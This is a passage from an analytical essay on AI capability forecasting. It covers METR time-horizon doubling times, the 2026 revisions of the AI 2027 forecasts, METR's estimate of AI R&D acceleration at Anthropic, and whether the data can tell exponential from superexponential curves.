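where *σ* measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about six times the unaided output when AI can do half the tasks, and more than 360 times when it can do 90%. (With *σ* at zero the ceilings are two and ten, as in Kwa's model.) AI labour isn't unlimited, though. If the chips can supply only as much of it as the human staff already provide, output can at most double, however capable the AI is. More capability then just spreads the same compute over more tasks.

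Each side of the loop has a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The smaller of the two returns, *r*, decides the outcome in the long run:

$$\text{growth rate of AI technology}\;\propto\;(\text{cumulative research})^{\,r-1}$$

Progress keeps accelerating and reaches a finite-time singularity only if the capability return and the efficiency return both exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustains itself in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the lower return in 80% of them.

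Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's time horizons, taking their doubling time as four to seven months and assuming that the share of research tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. Ordinary exponential growth in the horizon is therefore enough for a strong capability return. Most of the doubt is about efficiency progress, which the horizon doesn't measure and for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An efficiency return of exactly 1.07 would also produce a very gentle explosion, because each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%. The model also leaves out companies' need for compute for training and experiments, which could stop the loop even when both returns are high.

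### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts began to move earlier again within a few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update kept the model's structure but switched to METR's TH1.1 task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Based on this evidence, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

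Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three work years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about what a given time horizon means, and it probably affected his forecast less than the shorter doubling time did. With *d* at 0.9 and constant growth in effective compute, as in the earlier table, shortening the first doubling to four months brings forward the date of a three-work-year horizon by almost a year. Lowering the threshold to one work year brings the date forward by less than two more months.

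By August, the forecasters had lost some confidence in the time horizon as the basis of the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the horizon's weaknesses huge. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about *d* get vastly different dates. The forecasters kept the horizon but added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up coders and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company.

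They favour the coding speed-up, and a simple version of the method needs only three numbers. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The part above one, *u* − 1, doubles at a steady rate until *u* reaches the level of an automated coder:

$$\text{time to automated coder}=T_u\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up *u*₀ of 2, a doubling time *T*ᵤ of five months, and a final speed-up of 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028.

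Raising the final speed-up from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds less than four months. The date depends more on the present speed-up, for which estimates vary widely. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, from a METR experiment whose estimates ran up to 1.2. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 averaged 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

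Both the experiments and the surveys have known faults. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its experiments probably understate the effect, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task hard to interpret. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company reword its survey questions, ask more people and offer finer response options.

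For revenue, the forecasters relate the leading company's annual revenue to a general index of AI ability and guess how much it would earn when it reached the milestone. The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. But the methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because the same person chose the inputs to all three, and the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

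### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured the loop much more directly. A small team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

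The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

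If time horizons rose in step with this index, a pace of 1.9 would cut their doubling time almost in half. But a one-year average can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the year, so the result is equally consistent with a one-time drop in doubling time and a steady decline.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

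Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it might speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they relied on redacted material. It says much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

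In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, which suggests that Anthropic's private estimate was not far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

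### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published the forecast that now represents the group's position. They interpreted METR's figures as an AI research speed-up of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation on METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives speed-ups from 1.2 to 2.4, without accounting for uncertainty in the 80% figure.

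Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making coders 1.7 times as fast, because labour is only one input to research and AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute. In Kwa's February model, with values from the middle of his ranges and even ignoring diminishing returns, AI would have to multiply research labour about 35 times to produce that speed-up, which means doing 97% of the work. With the values that give labour the most weight, the factor is still more than eight. Either research labour matters more than the model allows, or METR's estimate overstates AI's contribution.

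A speed-up that large by November was also unlikely in the forecasters' own model. Its probability was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings from August, the most aggressive of the three. The forecasters then kept only the simulated runs that matched the speed-up, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The forecast was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

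This filtering is the least convincing part of the update. It relies on a small and unusual set of runs, in which AI typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The result was so unlikely under the model that it is also a reason to suspect the model. The forecasters suspect it too and list several possible faults, but they did not firmly conclude which one was responsible.

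Simpler extrapolations gave somewhat later dates. A linear extrapolation of the recent rise in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate gave late 2027, and an exponential fitted to the staff's reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. These methods hardly use time horizons. They depend heavily on information from a single company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from several.

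The table tracks the three forecasters' overall medians. SC, AC and SAR are different milestones, so a difference between the dates for two of them does not mean that a forecast changed. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also be an automated coder (AC), so the SAR date cannot be earlier than the AC date.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
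| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 | none | starting point |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | mid-2032 | none | model structure |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none | new data, then parameters |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | new anchors and parameters |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | not given here | not given here | new anchors and parameters |
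| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

In their August and November forecasts, the forecasters assumed that no one would deliberately slow AI down, which they had not done consistently before. They also disagreed more about the risk of a long delay than their medians show. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ended in 2030, Halstead's in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070.

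Lifland's forecast changed the most in November. In August he gave a 50% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030, and 12 weeks later he expected the harder milestone in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. He thinks some people overreacted and that much of what METR reported should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies.

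### Evidence for a weaker loop

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Google DeepMind's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. DeepMind's models had also recently caught up with those of rivals thought to have better internal AI. If better internal AI were already the main driver of progress, those rivals should have pulled further ahead. He grants that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which would weaken the point.

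Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind, mainly over the size of the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The reported speed-up reached a factor of 12 in October, in informal polls that METR treats as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of seven, which he had used himself to account for METR's estimate, has the odd implication that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to giving up frontier AI.

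OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts this to a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. These figures understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Still, asking researchers what they would trade probably gives a better estimate than asking how many times faster they feel.

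He also proposes another cause for the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute but not compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more of it. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, implies that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Combined with the figures from OpenAI's survey, this gives a total speedup of nearly 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well short of its central estimate for Anthropic. How much each cause contributes matters more for the feedback loop than the total does, because better AI can make the next AI better still, while a company that has moved more of its chips to experiments must buy or free up more chips to repeat the gain.

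## Whether the doubling time has fallen, and how the projections compare

If AI is speeding up AI research, METR's time horizons should eventually double faster than they used to. Since 2024 the doubling time has already been roughly half the original trend's seven months. For the AI 2027 curve to hold, it must keep falling.

### The estimates so far

The table lists the main estimates up to January 2026. The first is from METR's original paper. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated the possible faster pace of 2024 at a doubling every four months, based on the six newest models in that paper. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt compared single years. The last five rows come from METR's release of TH1.1. A dash means the estimate did not include that figure.

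| Date of estimate | Suite | Models released in | Number of models | Doubling time in days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 13 | 212 | 171 to 249 |
| July 2025 | TH1 | 2024 to early 2025 | 6 | about 120 | – |
| August 2025 | TH1 | 2024 | – | 185 | – |
| August 2025 | TH1 | January to August 2025 | – | 135 | – |
| January 2026 | TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 17 | 196 | 162 to 223 |
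| January 2026 | TH1 | 2023 to 2025 | some of the 17 | 165 | 129 to 211 |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | up to 11 | 131 | 107 to 161 |
| January 2026 | TH1 | 2024 to 2025 | some of the 17 | 109 | – |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | up to 11 | 89 | – |

The two estimates for 2023 to 2025 cover the same period and mostly the same models, so the drop from 165 to 131 days comes almost entirely from the change of task suite. Horizons measured on the new suite are lower for old models and higher for recent ones, which makes the trend line steeper. The next table shows this for some of the models METR tested on both suites, with 50% horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets.

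| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Calculated from only the first and last of these models, the horizon's doubling time was 172 days on TH1 and 151 days on TH1.1. METR thinks the trend differs slightly because the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but both calculations used the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not retested.

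Doubling times estimated from short periods, with only two or three models, are much less reliable. When METR changed its tasks, it also changed the software that runs its agents, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both. With Vivaria, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released five and a half months later, had 122. With Inspect, they had 78 and 164. The doubling time between these two models is therefore 441 days with Vivaria and 155 with Inspect. Most of that difference is probably noise, since METR found that the software had only a small effect overall.

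The estimates also depend on where a period starts and ends. METR's doubling time of four months and Greenblatt's of 185 days (about six months) both describe the pace around 2024. Greenblatt dated models by public release, which puts o3 in 2025. METR's estimate covered six models released up to early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested by then.

Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the whole fall in the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, these errors barely affected the doubling time, even when counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

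### The November 2026 figure

By spring 2026, TH1.1 could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. Its November update used TH2, which has harder tasks whose answers can still be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

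The 27 hours can't be compared directly with earlier horizons, because a model that reaches 27 hours on the harder tasks might have had a longer horizon on the old ones. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the two figures were comparable, going from 12 hours to 27 in nine and a half months would mean a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the old pace. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 would give a little over four months, but the same problem applies.

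The doubling time is easier to compare because it would not change if a suite lowered every horizon by the same factor. TH1 and TH1.1 gave doubling times of 109 and 89 days (3.6 and 2.9 months) for models released since 2024, and the November figure is no shorter than either. This is some evidence that the doubling time fell and then stopped falling, although switching from TH1 to TH1.1 alone changed the estimate by 20 days.

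### One step or a continuing fall

METR's January estimates of the doubling time fall from 196 days when the fit starts in 2019 to 131 days when it starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. Either a steady decline or a single drop in the doubling time would produce this pattern. Suppose the doubling time was seven months until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and 3.5 months from then on. With models spread evenly through time, a straight line fitted through the end of 2025 would give a doubling time of 6.4 months if it started in 2019, 4.9 months if it started in 2023 and 4.0 months if it started in 2024. The estimates fall because each later start drops more of the slow period.

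Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the single step against smoother kinds of acceleration. It used four measures of AI ability: METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1, Epoch's own general index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months, then added one more result to the early data and repeated the test. They also tried spreading progress evenly over the days between releases, because companies that release models more often can otherwise seem to be improving faster.

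Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. If the old doubling time was seven months, the new one would be 2.3 to 3.5 months. METR's later figure of 3.6 months is close to the slow end of this range, as one would expect if the pace changed once and then stayed the same.

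WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error.

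Epoch AI's result only weakly favours the single step. On any one measure, several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The cause is also uncertain, because the label "reasoning models" covers several changes that companies introduced within the same few months: more computing power at the time of answering, more reinforcement learning, and written reasoning.

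*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written just after the release of TH1.1, dates the acceleration in Epoch's general index to early 2024, months before the first reasoning model. It attributes the acceleration to companies devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and argues that the fast pace wouldn't last because they could increase that share very quickly only while it was small. The author expected progress to start slowing in 2026 and the doubling time to be back at seven months in 2027.

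(The post's average of 3.5 months combines four months for models since 2024 and three for those of 2025 alone. These are close to METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the author has probably dated both periods a year too late.)

Even a temporary acceleration has a lasting effect. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make the horizon about ten times as long as two years at the old pace. According to the post, AI would then be two years ahead of the old trend and would stay there. Over the whole decade, the trend would be steep in the middle and equally shallow on either side, which poorly matches any curve that keeps bending upwards.

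METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is evidence against a large slowdown in 2026, but the prediction for 2027 is still open. Progress may also have sped up again. On the general index in METR's report on Anthropic, progress across all developers has been 1.4 times as fast since October 2025. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 3.5 months would have fallen to 2.5. METR's November figure doesn't show this, but a recent change might not be visible if the figure averages over models from before and after October 2025.

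Because ideas get harder to find, a steady doubling time may depend on increasing help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that to sustain the pace METR measured, Anthropic's researchers would now have to be working about ten times as fast as they could without AI. On this account, the feedback loop could exist even if the doubling time has stopped falling.

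The most direct test would compare the models of 2025 with those of 2026. Under the 10% rule, with a first doubling of 4.5 months from April 2025, the doubling time should fall from an average of 4.2 months over the rest of 2025 to 3.2 months over 2026. As more results came in, Greenblatt's estimate of the 2025 doubling time fell from 135 days (about 4.4 months) in August to about 3.5 months in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The later estimate is shorter than the 4.2 months expected under the rule and nearly the same as METR's latest figure.

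The latest figure doesn't rule out the AI 2027 curve, however. The curve's doubling time also averages 3.6 months over the twenty months from April 2025 to December 2026, so an exponential trend with that doubling time reaches almost exactly the same horizon in December 2026. After that the curve rises faster, because its next doubling takes 2.5 months instead of 3.6.

### Three projections from April 2025

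The AI 2027 simulations started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025. The table extends that horizon in three ways and leaves out any further research speed-up.

| Doubling time | August 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 7 months | 22 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Constant 4.5 months | 28 minutes | 51 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 28 minutes | 54 minutes | 12 hours |

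GPT-5 was the first major test of the superexponential model. METR gave it an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3 and Claude Opus 4. *tdko's shortform* called this strong evidence against the model, because the graph on the AI 2027 website showed four hours by the end of 2025. Reaching four hours would have required an almost tenfold increase over GPT-5's horizon within five months.

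Lifland agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario, but replied that the graph was a simplified version of the model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model itself. The table supports Lifland on this. The 10% rule and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months both give 28 minutes for August 2025, and METR's 95% interval for GPT-5, 8 to 65 minutes, includes all three projections. The result was strong evidence against the published graph but couldn't distinguish one doubling time from another. METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon also rose, from two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes, when METR retested GPT-5 on TH1.1.

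By the end of 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons supported opposite conclusions about whether the doubling time had fallen. On TH1, the best 50% horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.8 months. But Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, and METR's highest was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month. Both were slightly below even the seven-month projection, while the 10% rule projected 54 minutes.

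Earlier, the two horizons had risen together. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* thought the 80% results showed a rapid rise up to o3 and then a return to the old slope at a higher level. This fits Greenblatt's suggestion in August 2025 that o3 might have brought a one-time jump. If so, the 80% horizons showed no continuing acceleration in late 2025.

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, where the usual ratio had been four or five. Part of this gap came from a fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons and, as tdko notes, raised 80% horizons a little, but these changes were too small to close the gap.

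### Opus 4.6 and a forecast for 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 looked like much better evidence for superexponential growth. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then at 12 hours after the correction, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. At face value, that is a doubling time of about two months. Redwood Research says that Opus 4.5 had already beaten Greenblatt's expectations and that Opus 4.6 beat them again, and that he found the two surprises together more telling than one.

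The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exact, the interval would allow anything from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks. On the same day, METR published its result for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2. tdko attributed the whole pattern to noise. One model far above the trend line is also weak evidence that the doubling time is falling, because a one-off jump would look the same.

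In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the recent pace was faster. By early March she thought this forecast was far too low and expected more than 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

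She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. Agents had also used unusually precise specifications to write a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. With ten months of fast progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

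METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her revision, but this doesn't show that the first was right. Cotra, who works at METR, was forecasting for tasks like those in the old suite, and she doubted that her colleagues could write enough hard ones to measure a horizon of 100 hours. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 75 hours by late November. Starting instead from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, gives 33 hours. The whole gap between 75 and 27 hours could come from the harder tasks, an overestimate in February, or both. This is a serious problem for anyone using these results to judge the curve, because the projections for December 2026 from a constant 4.5-month doubling time and from the 10% rule differ by little more than a factor of two.

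### Where the horizon stands in late 2026

If the best 80% horizon is still a fifth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5.4 to 6.8 hours. With Opus 4.5's much wider gap between the two, it implies 2.5 hours. All of these estimates are above the seven-month projection of 1.8 hours and below the 10% rule's 12 hours. To match the 10% rule, the 80% horizon would have to be nearly half the 50% horizon, or METR's new tasks would have to understate horizons by about a factor of two compared with the old tasks. The second is quite possible, so this comparison is stronger evidence against the old trend than against the AI 2027 model.

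Naam's critique of both AI 2027 and METR allows a similar comparison. It compares each with the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results, using a general index of AI ability, were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times the companies' figures. The scenario's horizons were therefore about three times those extrapolated from METR's results, which puts the METR extrapolation about six months behind the scenario at the present doubling time.

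Forecasters who expected steadier growth have also been wrong. In August 2025 Greenblatt predicted a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He allowed for slightly superexponential growth in that period but expected a large effect only later, because a plain exponential still fitted the data well and because people seem to need skills for tasks of several months that they don't need for tasks of a day or a week. A 27-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach two working weeks in about May 2027.

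Greenblatt also gave a 10% or 15% probability that superexponential growth would cut the average doubling time to 85 days, half what he expected, before AI could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability. He thought Kokotajlo would put the probability at about 35%. The measured doubling time of 110 days is much shorter than Greenblatt's central expectation but still longer than 85 days. Reaching 85 days wouldn't settle their disagreement by itself, because they would also have to agree that superexponential growth was the cause.

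### AI 2027 at three-quarters speed

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. Their overall figure was about 65%. Different ways of averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%. Individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought aggregating this way was a worse measure. In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

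The average combines very uneven results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to win many users.

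For time horizons, the score depends on which projection is graded. METR's 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen to match the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph on the website. The first score is a success for the model but only modest evidence for the shape of its curve. As the table of projections shows, a constant 4.5-month doubling time and the 10% rule gave horizons only three minutes apart at the end of 2025, so a forecaster with the right doubling time and the wrong curve would have scored almost as well.

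Because the curve steepens, progress at 75% of the projected pace leaves the horizon well under 75% of its projected length. At that pace, the growth that the 10% rule projects for 15 months takes 20, and the 80% horizon in December 2026 is 3.6 hours instead of 12. At 65% it is 2.4 hours. The forecasters' overall score also includes revenue, valuations and computing power, so it isn't a measurement of the horizon, but 3.6 hours is within the rough range of 2.5 to 6.8 hours that METR's November figure implies.

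AI's contribution to AI research, unlike its time horizon, may be ahead of the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored this contribution as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right. In the scenario, time horizons and the research speed-up rise together. If the horizon is about six months behind and the speed-up is five months ahead, either one of these estimates is badly wrong or the horizon and the speed-up are less closely linked than the AI 2027 model assumed.

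## Whether the data can tell one curve from another

The 10% rule and a constant doubling time of 3.6 months give almost the same horizon for December 2026, but only the first curve reaches infinity, about two years later. Many pairs of curves similarly agree wherever there are results to compare them with and diverge soon afterwards.

titotal made such a pair from METR's original 80% horizons, when there were only 11 of them. One curve is the AI 2027 hyperbola, with its three parameters fitted to the data instead of chosen by judgement. It starts at 9.5 minutes, takes 4.6 months over its first doubling and has a reduction fraction of 8.4%. The other is a quadratic in log horizon, also with three parameters, which starts at the same 9.5 minutes but doubles every 5.5 months at first. With April 2025 as the start, titotal's fitted values give these horizons:

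| Date | Hyperbola | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| April 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| April 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| December 2026 | 5.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| April 2028 | 4.2 work months | 27 hours |
| April 2029 | 800 work years | 1.2 work months |

Over the six years with data, the curves differ by at most about 15%, while METR's estimate for a single model could be off by a factor of two in either direction. In November 2029, the hyperbola reaches infinity, while the quadratic reaches about four work months.

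The results since then have not settled which curve is right. METR's latest figures imply an 80% horizon of very roughly 2.5 to 6.8 hours, a range that includes the hyperbola's value for December 2026 and narrowly excludes the quadratic's. A refitted quadratic with a slightly shorter doubling time would also pass through the range.

### Why METR stopped at a straight line

Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential, which has only two parameters and already explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizon. They had 12 frontier models and expected a curve with more parameters to fit the noise. A double exponential, for instance, includes the plain exponential as a special case, so it can never fit the data worse. Early results on an S-shaped curve, as with the RE-Bench scores, can't show where it will level off.

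That is a good reason not to forecast with a more flexible curve, but it isn't evidence that the true curve is straight. If horizons since 2019 had followed titotal's hyperbola exactly, a straight line through evenly spaced models would still have had an R² of about 0.99.

Kwa and colleagues also report that a hyperbola fitted poorly, which seems to contradict titotal. They were probably testing a much sharper kind, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are about 11 doublings apart, so on that curve the last doubling would have to be a thousand times as fast as the first. titotal's hyperbola has an extra parameter that controls its sharpness, and its doubling time falls by less than 60% over the same period.

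A later version of METR's paper adds o3, which lies further above the long-run trend line than would be likely by chance (*p* = 0.006). This counts against a single straight line since 2019, but doesn't favour a steady bend over a sudden change of slope. The paper recommended testing whether the slope changed at some date (a change-point analysis) if the faster growth continued.

### Four shapes and one exam

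In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Moss fitted four curve shapes to METR's TH1.1 results for models up to GPT-5.2. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together using item response theory, a method from educational testing, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then fits the trend.

Suppose 200 students sit an exam. A raw percentage is a poor measure of ability, because it depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory gives each student an ability score, and gives each question both a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. In Moss's version, the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. The chance that AI *j* passes task *i* is

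$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where *θ* is ability, *b* difficulty and *a* discrimination. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task, because two tasks of the same length can differ a great deal. The differences turned out to be very large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

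Moss's model treats each AI's ability as a point on a curve over time, plus a random amount for that AI. Moss tried four shapes for the curve: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve, which levels off. The table gives the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, the second of which is Lifland's threshold for an automated coder. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the date if the curve's shape and the model's other assumptions are right.

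| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The two thresholds are about 10.5 doublings apart. The straight line takes 46 months to cover them, or 4.4 months per doubling, and the quadratic takes 25 months, or 2.4 months per doubling. Moss points out that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats METR's human times as exact.

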